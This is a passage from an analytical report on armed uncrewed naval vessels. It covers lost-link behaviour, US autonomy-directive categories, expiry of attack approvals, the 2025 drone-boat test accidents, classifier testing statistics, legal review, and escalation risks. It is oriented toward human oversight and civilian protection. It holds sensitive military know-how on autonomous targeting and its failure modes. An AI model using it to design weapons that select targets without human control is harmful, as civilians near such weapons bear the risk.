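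Uncrewed vessels can be captured. In September 2026, Iran said it had captured an American underwater drone that malfunctioned during a survey (Military Times, *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems*, 2026). CENTCOM replied that the drone was an older model with no classified sonar or radar. It later said that two Iranian boats had tried to seize an uncrewed Saildrone surface vessel in the Strait of Hormuz and that US forces had destroyed the boats. Neither account mentions a lost link, but a vessel that stops whenever it loses contact would be easier to capture.

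Having a boat disable itself keeps its equipment from the enemy but is expensive. If two dozen Corsairs, at about $1.1 million each, had sunk themselves during the Starlink outage, the Navy would have lost about $26 million in under an hour. Wiping the memory is cheaper and leaves the boat afloat, but it also destroys the images and logs that investigators would need after a questionable attack.

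Planners can combine these behaviours. An armed patrol boat might hold position for ten minutes with its weapons locked, then return by a route that avoids traffic. This seems the best default in busy waters, because it limits harm to civilians and a short outage disrupts the patrol very little.

### Sea Baby under jamming

Jamming can change a boat's legal and practical category mid-mission, from remotely piloted to autonomous. Operators mostly pilot Ukraine's Sea Baby from a station ashore, but Military Times reports that its AI-assisted targeting and navigation systems let it operate autonomously when communications are jammed or degraded.

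"Operate autonomously" could mean that the boat steers to coordinates already entered, or that it searches for its own target from a description. In an intermediate case, it might follow and hit a particular frigate that the operator picked out on camera before the link failed.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) doesn't bind Ukraine, but its definitions help to separate these cases. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, though its software may track the target and guide the weapon to it. A Sea Baby that completes its run against the chosen frigate would therefore be semi-autonomous. If it loses that frigate in smoke and its software selects another ship, it has acted as an autonomous weapon system. The directive counts "a particular flotilla" as a specific group, but not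 a type of ship, so an order to hit any frigate of a certain class would also leave the selection to software.

The public evidence doesn't show which of these a jammed Sea Baby can do. Military Times mentions targeting alongside navigation, which suggests at least some targeting functions keep running. It doesn't say which ones, or whether a person must have approved the target before the link failed. The SBU's public claim of AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting omits the same details.

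Jamming can still be a problem for Sea Babies that carry small attack drones. A fibre-optic cable connects some of these drones to the boat, and radio jamming can't disrupt it. But the boat has no crew, so unless the operators are at the other end of the cable, the drone's picture has to reach them over the boat's own link, which an enemy can jam.

An American boat designed to choose its own targets under jamming would generally need senior Pentagon approval, even if people normally steered it, because the directive covers weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Until 2023, American policy also explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets after losing communications. The matching paragraph of the current directive omits this rule, but the directive's definitions have much the same effect for a weapon approved only as semi-autonomous.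 The text may change again. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a presidential memo of 5 June requires an updated directive.

### When an approval goes out of date

Suppose an officer approves an attack on a warship 20 nautical miles from an explosive boat, and the link then fails. At 35 knots, the boat needs about 34 minutes to cover the distance. In that time, a warship moving at 12 knots can travel nearly 7 nautical miles, so if no sensor is following it, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 148 square nautical miles. If 12 other vessels enter the area each hour, about seven will have entered by the time the boat arrives.

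The approval depended on several facts, some of which go out of date much sooner than others. The target's identity can become uncertain within minutes if the track breaks off near another ship. Suppose a cargo ship was three nautical miles from the target warship at that moment, and each can travel at up to 12 knots in any direction. They could meet after 7.5 minutes, and from then on a position alone may not show which ship is which. This time is the distance between the ships divided by the sum of their top speeds. The limit doesn't apply while the track is unbroken, provided the software hasn't confused the two ships.

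The boat covers 4.4 miles in 7.5 minutes, but it gains only 2.9 miles on a warship sailing directly away. The officer should therefore give or renew the approval when the boat is within about three miles of the warship. At roughly that distance, a camera two metres above the water can first show the warship's whole hull, so the officer would also have a fresh picture to judge.

The situation around the target can change even faster. A ferry travelling at 20 knots can come alongside a stationary warship two miles away in six minutes.

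| What to check again | What may have changed | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The ship ahead is the approved target | Another ship is now in the expected position | An unbroken track, or a new picture that a person has examined |
| No civilians are dangerously close | A ferry or fishing boat has arrived | Camera and radar just before the attack |
| The target is still lawful | The warship has surrendered; a ferry has stopped carrying troops | Sometimes a camera, often only intelligence |
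| The boat's position is right | Spoofing has shifted it | Radar and landmarks |
| The order still stands | A ceasefire has begun; a commander has changed the rules | A message from people |

A boat that has lost its communications link cannot detect a ceasefire with its cameras, so it will continue an attack after the order has been cancelled unless the order had a time limit.

An approval should name the target, the area and the latest time for the attack. It should lapse when that time runs out, when the target leaves the area, or when the vessel loses track of the target for long enough that another ship could have taken its place. Similarly, the U.S. Department of Defense directive requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". A weapon that has lost its link can't obtain that input,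 so it must end the engagement.

A strict time limit has a military disadvantage, because the enemy could turn the boat away by jamming only the last few miles. The directive says that reducing failures doesn't mean never engaging targets. But the limit need not be short everywhere. If the nearest other ship is 30 miles from the warship, by the same calculation it would take 75 minutes before the two could be confused, more than twice as long as the run. The officer would still need good evidence that the sea was that empty, including of small boats without AIS, and a reason to expect that the order would stand. A fixed pier is unlikely to be confused with another target, so the limit can depend on when workers or ships are likely to arrive.

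A 1907 Hague convention allows drifting contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. It also bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. The convention doesn't mention uncrewed boats, but an explosive boat left armed and adrift after a failed attack endangers passing ships in the same way.

### The accidents of 2025

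On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

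Some weeks later, during another test off California, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and identified the boats' makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) infers from the footage that the stalled boat was a Corsair and the moving one a 16-foot BlackSea GARC. Neither account establishes whether software or a person was steering the moving boat.

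The Maritime Executive also states that a human participant sent the stray command in June, but the Navy didn't say that in its statement to DefenseScoop. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. That explanation is plausible, particularly because the boats combined products from several companies, but only one anonymous source supports it. Two other people told Reuters that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety. Neither Reuters nor DefenseScoop reports how many hours or runs the tests included, so an accident rate can't be calculated.

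The June and July incidents show two faults that matter for armed boats. In June, the boat carried out a command it should have rejected, because a vessel under tow has no reason to start its engine. A simple lock could prevent this, and an armed boat needs the same kind of lock on its weapon. In July, a boat stopped after a fault and ended up in another boat's path. A lost-link rule that stops every boat at once therefore needs a plan for keeping them apart.

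### Collision rules and what they leave untested

The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea cover all vessels, including warships, on the high seas and connected waters, and their definition of a vessel doesn't mention a crew. An uncrewed boat has to keep clear of other traffic whether or not lawyers decide it can be a warship. For example, when two power-driven vessels meet head-on, each must turn to starboard. When they cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way.

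The rules also require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". Lawyers disagree about whether cameras and microphones can satisfy a duty written for people. An operator ashore could plausibly keep the lookout using live video and sound, but only while the link works. If it fails, the vessel's own sensors have to take over, or the vessel has to slow down or stop.

A boat that has lost its link but can still steer must obey the ordinary rules. A stalled boat may be "not under command", meaning that some exceptional circumstance prevents it from manoeuvring, and other power-driven vessels must then keep out of its way. Large vessels signal this with two red lights at night or two black balls by day. Vessels shorter than 12 metres, including the Corsair and the GARC, do not have to show these signals, so the crew of a passing ship may have no sign that a small drone boat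 has stalled.

Good results in collision avoidance are very weak evidence of reliable targeting. To avoid a ship, software needs its position and movement, and it can treat a ferry and an enemy frigate alike. A boat could pass 10,000 harmless vessels without hitting any of them while its classifier labels 3% of them, or 300 vessels, as hostile.

On its final run, an explosive boat has to suspend collision avoidance for its target while still avoiding every other vessel. Ordinary voyages don't test this. If the software swaps the tracks of a target warship and a nearby ferry during the run, the boat will avoid the warship and head for the ferry.

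### Who commands the boats when the mother ship is lost

A mother ship, the crewed vessel that controls and supports uncrewed ones, is an obvious target. After the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier group deployed with an uncrewed vessel, Shephard published *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (17 November 2026), on what happens to uncrewed vessels if the ship controlling them is lost.

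The US Navy has ideas about who should control uncrewed vessels but has not published a full plan. Admiral Daryl Caudle, its chief, wants a commander for robotic systems within a strike group, though he said in February that "we're not there yet", according to Breaking Defense (2026). Defense Daily's *Caudle* reports that he hinted a new class of frigate may first serve as a control ship for such systems. *Concept of Operations for USVs*, by Navy lieutenant Cregge (2023), proposes putting lieutenants in charge of groups of uncrewed vessels, with small teams working from a mother ship while the vessels sail with no one aboard. All three ideas would give the vessels a clear commander. But if the commander, operators and equipment are on one ship, a single hit could remove them all.

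Navies have long had rules for passing command to another officer when a commander dies. A ship taking over an uncrewed boat also needs the right radio, software and access codes, operators who know the boat, and a record of the boat's current orders. *Roosevelt* personnel had operated Seahawk in exercises near Hawaii earlier in 2026, as The Straits Times reports, but another ship's crew may have no such practice.

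The Navy also plans "Delegated Autonomy Levels" to define what any unit, crewed or not, may do independently. Military Times reports that the levels will depend partly on how well a unit can sense the situation and act without waiting for headquarters. A U.S. Navy document from January 2026 links delegated autonomy to "demonstrated situational competency". A crewed destroyer can demonstrate this by judging an unfamiliar situation. If an uncrewed boat has only shown that it can navigate, that justifies letting it sail home alone but not letting it choose a target.

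Attack approvals should lapse when control passes to a new commander, because that commander hasn't examined the evidence behind them. This gives the enemy another reason to strike the mother ship, since its boats would briefly be unable to attack. Preparing several ships to take over is a better remedy than letting the boats fight on alone, which would leave them acting on outdated approvals.

Distance limits what any successor can do. Caudle said in October that Ukraine's methods would be hard to repeat across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. A Corsair with a range of 1,000 miles can't return to a distant port if its mother ship sinks in mid-ocean. Even Seahawk, which was built to run for months, may need fuel from the ship that takes command. The Maritime Executive reports that the Navy released pictures in September of the destroyer *Chafee* practising refuelling with it.

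The mother ship may also survive and lose only its antennas. If another ship takes over the boats and the mother ship then repairs them, one ship could order the boats to return while the other orders them to advance. The boats need a rule, set before they sail, for which ship to obey, but they should obey an order to stop from either one.

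## Testing and approval before deployment

Before a boat sails, a navy has to test its software rules, such as which ship to obey when two send conflicting orders, along with the classifier, the forecast and the operator's display. Senior officials then have to decide whether the results justify arming the boat.

### From permitted use to monitoring at sea

One example is a small USV that guards an anchored tanker. Its software labels approaching boats and alerts an operator, who alone can order an attack. The testers must first write down where and how the navy will use it, for example in one stretch of the Gulf, by day, with visibility above two miles. They also define a failure, such as labelling a fishing boat hostile, and set the highest failure rate the navy will accept. They must do this before they see any results, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to fit whatever the software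 achieved. If the navy and the maker can't agree on whether the USV may ever fire without approval, the programme should stop at this point, because later tests can't settle that question.

Testers then check each component separately, using data its developers have never had. They run the classifier on pictures from the boat's own camera, compare the route forecast with a straight-line projection, jam the radio link and send stray commands to the weapon lock. These tests are fairly cheap and show where a fault lies. The programme should stop if the classifier labels too many fishing boats as hostile, even if its average accuracy is excellent. It should also stop if the weapon lock opens wrongly even once. The standard for the lock is stricter because a classifier will always make some errors, whereas engineers can find and remove the fault that makes a lock open on a command it should reject.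 One of the 2025 accidents in California began with an inadvertent command to a boat under tow.

Components that pass their tests separately can still fail together. For instance, if the tracker loses a boat and gives it a new number when it reappears, the display may leave the old label beside another boat. The navy should therefore test the whole system with the sailors who will run it, rather than the maker's engineers, on an ordinary watch with the usual number of boats. Testers should plant wrong labels among the right ones and have other crews do the same task without the software. If the crews using the software attack more harmless boats in these exercises than the crews without it, or approve most of the planted errors, the navy shouldn't deploy it.

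Trials in fair weather with cooperative boats are too easy. Later trials need fog, darkness, a steep sea and a fishing fleet leaving harbour at dawn, as well as a separate team that uses jamming, spoofing and disguised boats in ways the developers haven't prepared for. Performance will fall, and the operator needs to know when it does. If the boat reports "camera unreliable" in fog, a commander can plan around the problem, but a boat that still gives confidence scores of 0.9 to shapes it can't resolve should not be deployed.

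These results determine the limits on the classifier's use. If it worked reliably with two miles of visibility but failed with one, the navy can set the software to withdraw its labels below two miles. If the boat can't measure visibility, the limit depends on an operator noticing the weather through the same camera the classifier uses, which is a reason to withhold approval. The navy should also withhold approval if the limits are too tight for the intended mission, because commanders would soon be under pressure to ignore them.

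From the first patrol, someone has to record what each flagged boat turned out to be, count the near misses, and compare the false-alarm rate on patrol with the rate in the tests. The navy should withdraw the software if the patrol rate exceeds the limit, if war changes the traffic, or if nobody is recording the outcomes.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials from three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials from six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports 378 uses of AI across the Pentagon, and some of the ten projects were at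 an early stage, so these proportions may not hold for the rest.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a navy wants evidence that the software will label fewer than 1 in 100 harmless boats hostile. It tests the software on *n* harmless boats and finds no such errors. If the trials are independent and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The navy therefore needs about 300 trials without an error to support a rate below 1%.

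The last column applies the bound to 10,000 harmless vessels, the number a fleet of 20 boats would meet in a month if each boat met 500.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong hostile labels a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true error rate may be far lower than the bound, but the trials can't show that. A demonstration with 30 boats and no mistakes is compatible with software that mislabels one harmless boat in ten. Measuring how often the software misses attackers requires separate trials, because tests on 300 fishing boats provide no evidence about that.

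A single failure raises the requirement to about 475 trials for the same 1% limit. Even good software will often fail at least once. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The maker may reasonably want to try again, but repeated attempts weaken the evidence. Software with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing one 300-trial test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. An assessor should therefore ask how many test series the maker ran, including those it abandoned.

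A computer can run 30,000 simulated approaches overnight, while 300 real ones of half an hour each take 150 hours at sea. But if the simulator draws every fishing boat with the same clean outline, thousands of runs depend on the same assumption about how fishing boats look. Simulation is best at finding failures, which testers can then try to reproduce on the water. A simulated record with no failures is much weaker evidence of how the system will perform at sea.

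### Repeated trials and software updates

The 3/*n* rule gives too low an upper bound when trials resemble one another. Suppose testers hire 10 boats in one harbour and send each past the camera 30 times. If the classifier either always or never mislabels a given boat, the 300 passes amount to only 10 trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

Real trials usually fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of passes per boat and *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the results for one boat resemble each other. With 30 passes per boat and *r* = 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so 300 passes are equivalent to about 44 independent trials and the bound is roughly 7%. Results from different boats in the same harbour may also be similar, because every pass shares the same light, background and local style of boat.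 Adding more boats there won't fix this, so a navy would learn much more from testing 30 boats in each of ten places than from testing 300 in one.

A software update can invalidate these results. Retraining a neural network may change millions of its parameters at once, and the network can then mislabel vessels that it used to label correctly. Suppose the old version mislabelled 60 of 3,000 recorded contacts and the new one mislabels 45. The new version may have corrected 40 old errors and made 25 new ones, and all 25 might involve small fishing boats. Testers can find the new errors without going back to sea by running both versions on the same recordings and examining every contact that the two label differently. Recordings can't replace new sea trials if the update also changes how the autonomous boat moves, because its sensors record a different view of a contact when it approaches from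 another angle.

Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon instruction has required development teams to have a person review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The review rule concerns AI-generated code, but engineers can change a classifier's behaviour without new code by retraining it on new pictures, so a review of the code alone would miss the change.

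### What public trials cover

The public results for American vessels mostly concern seamanship. Leidos, for example, claims more than 200,000 nautical miles of safe autonomous operation. If "safe" means no collisions and each mile is an independent trial, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the collision rate of about one per 67,000 miles. This is useful, but miles in open ocean are weak evidence of safety in a crowded strait.

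There is less data on the Corsair. Even if all eight boats in the trial reported earlier had each run for 92 hours without a fault, the total of 736 boat-hours would support only the conclusion that the fault rate is below one in about 245 hours of operation, or ten days.

None of these results shows how well any targeting software works. Navies have a legitimate reason to keep some targeting figures secret, because an enemy who knew the software's weaknesses could choose a disguise to exploit them. Navies could still give these figures to legislators and independent testers, and publish the number of trials, the range of test conditions and whether the system met limits set in advance.

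### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its central rule requires the "appropriate levels of human judgment" described earlier, which a commander can exercise without approving each attack. It also requires a display that trained operators can understand, that shows the system's status and that provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

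The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are close to the plan above, calling for realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, an analysis of unexpected behaviour, and monitoring for changes that make new tests necessary. Changes made after the first operational tests need further checks to ensure that critical safety features haven't degraded. But the directive sets no acceptable failure rate or number of trials. It leaves a senior official to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so an officer who is told that a weapon "complies with 3000.09" still has to ask for its failure rate and how many trials it went through.

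Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software with new data, which a navy needs when an enemy changes its disguises. This requirement conflicts with the others because each reprogramming weakens the evidence from earlier trials. If a new version came out every week and each needed 300 half-hour trials with one boat, testing would take more than six full days a week.

Autonomous weapons generally need two rounds of senior approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the same officials must approve, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to vessels that aren't targets. A substantial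 change to the algorithms, mission, waters, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can require a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but this waiver doesn't cover the testing rules.

The table applies the 2023 text to three systems.

| System | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive boat that a person pilots into its target | Arguably outside the directive, as a manually guided munition; semi-autonomous if software completes the run against a target the person chose | No |
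| Classifier that advises an operator | Semi-autonomous if it is part of an armed boat's weapon system and the operator selects each target; outside the directive on an unarmed boat | No |
| Boat that selects and attacks its own target | Autonomous | Yes, twice, unless an exemption applies |

The directive doesn't apply to the unarmed scout in the middle row, even though its labels can lead to the same deaths as an armed boat's. The scout may send the label "hostile" to a destroyer, whose captain then fires a missile. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. A classifier performs only part of that chain. Treating every program that handles sensor data as a weapon would overload reviewers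 with radar trackers and chart displays, so a sensible boundary might be software that proposes a particular vessel as a target.

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon from senior review. The first is supervised systems that defend crewed platforms or installations against sudden or massed attacks by striking "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. The second is weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming. The third, and the most relevant here, is supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. A supervised gun on a USV could therefore be exempt from senior review even if it selects and fires at an approaching boat to defend the vessel.

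The exemption for uncrewed vessels is the hardest to justify. It isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks, as the one for crewed ships is, although losing an empty boat is much less serious than losing a crew. The text also leaves unclear whether a speedboat with people aboard counts as a materiel target. Supervision does provide a limit, because the operator must be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can't do that, so the gun should lock as soon as the link is lost.

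### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and gives the Pentagon and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them.

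The deadline for the directive was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, since neither a revised text nor a report of a missed deadline appears to be public. A legal adviser should therefore confirm which version is in force before relying on the 2023 rules. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

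There are serious arguments for deploying quickly. The memorandum says that rivals deploy autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can protect American forces and reduce harm to civilians. If a new boat would spare a crew from a dangerous patrol, two more years of tests would lead to deaths that the boat could have prevented. An enemy can also change its methods during long tests, leaving the results out of date.

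The Pentagon applies this reasoning in a memo on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later reissued the memo, so its terms may have changed. The memo doesn't cover attack boats, but limited approvals would suit them too. A navy could deploy the tanker guard in one area for three months, with alerts only, while it ran the trials needed for wider use. The risk is that the navy repeatedly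 renews an interim approval without collecting the data.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, put the objections to Hegseth in a letter a week after the order. Gallego (2026) warned that weakening the safeguards in the revision could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. The United States might lose access to bases after such an incident, and he argued that this gives adversaries a motive to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. He asked six questions, including whether anyone had assessed this danger and who was responsible for limiting civilian harm. A short deadline for writing a policy doesn't in itself shorten any weapon's tests, so part of his case depends on what the revision contains, but his point about manipulation holds under any version. An enemy who wants the boat to attack a fishing crew will try different tricks from one who wants to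 slip past it, so testers need to try both.

#### The Senate committee's draft rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules on 10 June, as part of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon couldn't remove it by editing a directive. Systems would have to allow human supervision, intervention or termination, allow manual control in a failure, and keep records of target-selection data and logic. A central repository would collect records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help estimate how often rare failures occur, because one boat's operating history is too short to reveal them.

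The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it would do little to slow their adoption. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, it was still uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate rules.

The rules also need staff to apply them. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds, as Liang notes. The office for responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Another Senate provision would create a robotics command with its own operational test authority. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described it as still a Senate-only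 proposal. A command with its own testers could get results faster, but the same commander would be responsible for both fielding the boats and reporting their faults.

#### Combat as a test

The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress to create it. Its planning team, Project Agincourt, aims to have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass legislation. In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders wrote that the military would choose which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat performance, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

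Combat is a realistic test, but it records successes more reliably than errors. A sunk warship is easy to count, but the results may omit a fishing boat that the software labelled hostile and an operator spared, or one that sank far from any camera. Under the 2023 directive, "fielding" includes the operational use of prototypes, so a boat that chooses its own targets would need the second senior approval before its first combat trial, unless an exemption or waiver applied.

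The Pentagon also approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report that NDTV reprinted as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The document is unclassified but unreleased, and the latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check the quotations in context.

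A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official described present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the official's assurance is stricter than the 2023 directive, which allows autonomous attacks after approval. Legislators who want to hold the Pentagon to the assurance would have to put it into law.

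### Legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States isn't a party, but its policy requires similar reviews. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the Department of Defense directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another legal review before fielding. Modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons also need a legal review.

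The legal reviewer examines the weapon in its intended use but doesn't authorise any particular attack. For a boat that selects its own target, the reviewer mainly has to decide whether a commander can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. A commander may be able to do this in an empty stretch of ocean but not in a busy strait, so the reviewer needs the test results, the target description and the expected traffic. An approval should state the waters and conditions to which it applies. If engineers add a new type of target, the boat may need another legal review as well as more testing.

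The counter-drone memo says lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the required information, and passive sensors and other non-weapons won't face extensive review. Ten days may be enough if the test file is complete. But under a similar rule for boats, a maker could describe a targeting classifier as a sensor and avoid most of the review.

Britain is a party to the Protocol, so it has a treaty duty to carry out Article 36 reviews. Its 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". American policy requires senior review of autonomous weapons but does not declare any such category unacceptable. The two policies may differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the American phrase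 "appropriate levels of human judgment". A boat that attacks within tight limits set by a commander might meet both standards.

### Records for an investigation

After a mistaken attack, investigators have to find out whether the sensors, the software, the display or a person went wrong. The 2023 directive requires technology that relevant personnel can audit, but it does not list the records to keep after an attack. Useful records would include the following.

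| Record | What investigators can establish |
|---|---|
| Original images, radar data and AIS messages, with times | What evidence was available, including any that the software missed |
| Software version, settings and alert threshold | Whether the same program produces the same label again |
| Every label and score for the contact | Whether the software wavered between "patrol boat" and "fishing boat" |
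| The operator's screen as it appeared | What the person could have known |
| Commands, approvals and radio calls, with times sent and received | Who ordered what, and whether a stop order arrived |
| Test results and limits in force | Whether the navy used the boat as approved |

Investigators can use the first three records to replay the case by running the saved version of the classifier on the original images and comparing the new label with the old one. If both are "patrol boat", they have reproduced the classifier's error and can look for similar errors in the test results. If the replay gives "fishing boat", the fault may lie in the tracker, the settings or an incomplete record. The operator's screen is separate evidence, because a compressed video feed may have blurred nets that are visible in the original images.

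Matching camera and radar records depends on accurate clocks. If the two clocks differ by 20 seconds, a boat at 14 knots moves about 144 metres between records that seem simultaneous. In a crowded anchorage, that could assign a label to the wrong vessel. Many systems take the time from navigation satellites, so spoofing the satellite signal can shift the clock as well as the reported position. A second clock aboard would help investigators detect the error.

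An explosive boat destroys its own records when it detonates, and jamming may stop it from sending copies during the final approach. Large merchant ships carry voyage data recorders in capsules built to survive a sinking, and an explosive boat could release a small floating recorder before impact. The enemy might find it first, so the data would need to be encrypted. A navy that considers this too risky should at least keep all the data the boat sent before contact was lost and record when that happened.

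Copies of the pictures should go to people outside the unit that carried out the attack, with a rule against deleting them before an investigation ends. Keeping the software version that labelled the boat is just as important, because if engineers replace it without saving a copy, nobody can repeat the calculation.

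## How these vessels could start or widen a conflict

If an uncrewed boat attacks the wrong ship and kills sailors, their government may choose its response the same night, even though investigators may need months to find out why the attack happened. If the government strikes back harder, or in new places, the conflict escalates. Uncrewed vessels and their software could contribute to escalation in four main ways, and people can intervene in each to prevent it.

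### Four routes to escalation

The most obvious way these vessels could start or widen a conflict is through a mistaken attack. For that to happen, the software has to mislabel a ship, the people in charge have to miss the error, the attack has to do serious harm, and the victim's government has to retaliate instead of accepting an explanation. The last condition is the most doubtful. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised for a mistake, and the United States did not retaliate. But the United States was leaning towards Iraq in its war with Iran at the time, and few governments would accept such an apology from an enemy.

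A navy may also mistake routine movement for preparation for an attack. Suppose a dozen boats leave harbour together to relieve a dozen that need fuel. The rival's software flags the unusual number, its commanders ready their own forces in case of an attack, and the first navy sees this as a threat. The weakest assumption here is that commanders will act on a pattern of movement without other evidence, but in a crisis they may. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a torpedo attack, largely because of confusing radar and sonar contacts. The attack almost certainly never happened, but North Vietnamese boats had attacked one of the destroyers two days earlier, and American aircraft bombed North Vietnam within a day of the report.

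Public plans to use drones in large numbers make such a misreading easier. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, has said he wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to gain time in a war, according to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026). Chinese commanders who know this could hardly ignore a large group of American boats heading for the strait, whatever its purpose.

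Automated systems could also respond faster than leaders can consult. This would widen a conflict only if both sides had weapons that could act within seconds and allowed them to do so without human approval, and if the exchange did so much damage that leaders felt unable to stop. The easiest of these conditions to remove is the permission to act without approval, because governments can withhold it, but they may have political reasons to grant it. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had.

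Finally, leaders may take greater risks because no crew is aboard. They could send an empty boat where they would not send sailors, a rival could seize or sink it because nobody would die, and the owner could respond with force that kills people. The first two steps are plausible, but the third is doubtful because the owner has lost only a machine. Researchers have tested the third step more directly than the other two.

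### What the wargames found

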